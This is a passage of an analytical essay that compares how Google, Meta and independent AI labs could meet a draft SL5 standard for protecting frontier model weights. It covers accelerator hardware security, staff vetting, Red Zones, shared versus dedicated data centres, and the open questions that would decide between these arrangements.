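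Meta's one-gigawatt campus in El Paso would fit the rule better if a whole campus counts as one facility. Independent labs have no inherent advantage, because a rented or self-run training job can also become too large for one building.

Google would also have to change how it supervises a run, because its engineers have remote Python access to the training machines, which is close to what the draft forbids. But its standard deployment policy already rejects programs that don't come from submitted code. Applying a strict version of that check to every program that accesses Gemini's weights would be less work than building one from scratch, as an independent lab may have to.

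### Protection inside the accelerator

The draft asks for accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Each chip has to:

- prove its identity and firmware with a key built into the hardware
- block the host computer from reading its memory, under rules that the host can't change
- encrypt the traffic on its links to other chips
- refuse to run any code without a valid signature
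- detect or resist physical tampering with its processing cores and memory

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's current Blackwell chips rely on confidential computing in the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so the accelerator's security depends on the host. Commercial designs also don't claim to stop physical attacks. These gaps apply to Meta's Nvidia machines and to the GPUs an independent lab would rent or buy.

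Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the host may be able to leak the weights by running permitted operations in a particular order, though each operation is harmless alone (a "composition attack" in the draft). One research design, Ascend-CC, has the chip's firmware check that tasks run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers can merge the operations into larger programs and check each program as a whole. This wouldn't require the chip vendor's help but would probably make the lab's software harder to write.

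An assessor has only Google's own descriptions of its TPUs to rely on. For the platform that runs finished models, these descriptions cover several of the items on the list. They don't show that the chips in a large training cluster encrypt their links or resist tampering, and the confidential 8tx is mainly for running models.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes protecting weights against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes dedicated hardware protection for weights, partly for national security settings where today's isolated environments aren't strong enough. Even the best commercial accelerators may therefore not meet SL5 requirements.

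### Who may enter, and with whom

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels add interviews with the employee and references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

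Anything connected to the protected information must be inside a "Red Zone", built like the rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Only people at SenL-5 can enter one without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two approvals, at least one from a custodian.

Keeping two people present around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. That's cheap for one room. But if the Red Zone covers the halls of a one-gigawatt site, the company needs many more cleared technicians, or custodians who spend their days escorting other people.

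Google already has multi-party authorization and could move staff from its other sites, but it hasn't disclosed whether copying Gemini's weights requires two people. Meta has published even less. The draft requires a SenL-5 holder to escort vendors, so a lab that rents would have to put its own custodians in the supplier's building or get the supplier's staff through the same vetting. Either way, the arrangement would start to look like a site the lab runs itself. A self-run lab could design its staffing around the rule, but would have to recruit nearly everyone.

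Private vetting may not be good enough for any of these labs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can screen people well enough to stop the most capable states, and ask whether governments need to help. In her talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, and that strict limits on sharing information would reduce their productivity too much. She added that most engineers wouldn't want to move to a remote data center, which helps explain why the draft allows secure offices in cities.

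The draft is weak on outside checks because it lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a facility meets the standard. The task force lists as an open question whether that provides meaningful assurance. For an in-house lab, the person signing the certificate would work for the same company as the operator and the lab, so the certificate wouldn't replace the check that an outside customer would provide.

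### What Google and Meta can change sooner

Chip designers have to settle security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to talk to chip vendors years ahead. Google controls the design of its own accelerator, the TPU, and has already changed the hardware for security. It says it extended its Titanium security architecture to TPUs, starting with the Trillium generation, to meet the needs of its Private AI Compute service.

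The rest of that project shows how quickly one company can get its layers to work together. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google disabled the remote command line that administrators normally use on the service's servers. Ten consultants from NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the system. The project is the best evidence that integration can provide the kind of protection the draft describes, but the service runs finished models, and a training cluster is much harder to protect.

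An independent lab can have some influence over the company it rents from. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Anthropic's deal with Google will grow to 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027. A customer of that size can ask for security features, though Google would decide whether to add them. If Google built them into every TPU, DeepMind would benefit too.

Meta can't change Nvidia's chips, but it can still add protections to unfinished buildings, such as its El Paso site. Thiergart and colleagues want radio shielding and power filtering included in the original construction where possible, because a spy can learn something about a computation from stray signals and changes in power use. But Meta can leave El Paso after four years, and shielded halls would be expensive and might not appeal to the next tenant.

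A shared platform slows both companies down in other ways. A shared fleet is efficient partly because teams can use each other's idle machines, but a Weight Enclave can't lend its machines out. Meta's scheduler, MAST, chooses the region for a job and its data, but an enclave's location is fixed in advance. Accommodating either restriction for one lab means adding exceptions to software that thousands of other engineers depend on.

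Google presents the sharing as a strength, reassuring users in its announcement, *Private AI Compute*, that the service runs on the same in-house infrastructure as Gmail and Search. That's reasonable when the worry is sloppy security, but an assessor applying the SL5 draft would ask how much of that infrastructure the enclave could do without.

### The best case for integration

An integrated company can set up a small dedicated site more easily than a small lab can reproduce an integrated company's resources. Google could take one building, run only DeepMind's work in it, give it separate keys and administrators, and fill it with chips whose security it designed itself. It already employs people who write firmware, guard buildings and test its systems by attacking them. It can also run the finished model on its own machines, so the weights never have to go to another company. Banks and governments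 that buy computing from Google also help pay for protections that DeepMind can use.

An independent lab starting today would have to hire those teams and persuade a vendor to change its chips. In its first years, while its crew is learning, the lab may be in the bottom row of the invented table.

Most of this argument is about what Google could do. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has given DeepMind a separate building or separate administrators, and idle TPUs are expensive, which is a reason to doubt that it has. The argument is weaker for Meta because Meta does not control the chip and rents a lot of capacity from others.

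Integration also concentrates trust in one company. The draft requires encryption devices from two makers because a single maker's mistake could affect both. Google designs the accelerator, the security chip, the server board and much of the software that checks them, so one flawed design habit or one well-placed insider could affect several layers. Buying from different companies can add suppliers but make the system harder to break.

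### The best case for a small dedicated site

Thiergart argues that complexity creates more ways to attack a system, and that AI labs must radically simplify theirs to reach SL5. It's easier to leave software out of a new system than to remove it from an old one that other people use. The managers of a dedicated site can refuse any new software or visitor that doesn't help train the model, and a guard can recognize most of the people who come in.

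Unusual activity, such as a large outgoing transfer, would also stand out more at a site that only trains models than at a busy shared data center, where such a transfer could have many causes.

But training a frontier model takes a huge site. A one-gigawatt campus needs builders, electricians, repair crews and probably outside financing, so it's hard to keep the number of people involved small. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models rather than do the initial large-scale training. He thinks full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars and a lead role for the US government. A small site might therefore protect a model only after a larger, less secure site had trained it.

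The self-run lab would also still use Nvidia chips with the gaps the draft describes, unless it bought TPUs, in which case it would have to trust Google. If it then ran its model on rented clouds, thieves could steal the model there without breaking into the dedicated site.

### The facts that would decide between them

The two cases depend on facts that an assessor could find out, at least with access to the companies:

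- **Separation.** If DeepMind has its own training machines, keys and administrators, Google already has much of what a dedicated site offers. If Google's other teams can use the same accounts and overrides, the dedicated site looks better.
- **The crew.** The self-run site's lead in the invented example disappears if its staff are only slightly more likely than a cloud company's to let a thief in. Its record of incidents and its results in simulated attacks would be better guides than its size.
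- **Where finished weights go.** A lab that puts its best model on other companies' machines gets much less from a secure training site.
- **The chips.** The draft lists as an open question whether accelerators with the required protections will exist in time. Google's advantage shrinks if Nvidia sells them to everybody, and grows if only Google can build them for itself.
- **The size of the run.** If the largest models need several sites, none of the four arrangements can follow the enclave rule without a new way to train.

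Separation matters most for DeepMind, because Google already designs its accelerators and can run Gemini on its own machines. Meta would also have to show that it keeps its best weights off rented machines.
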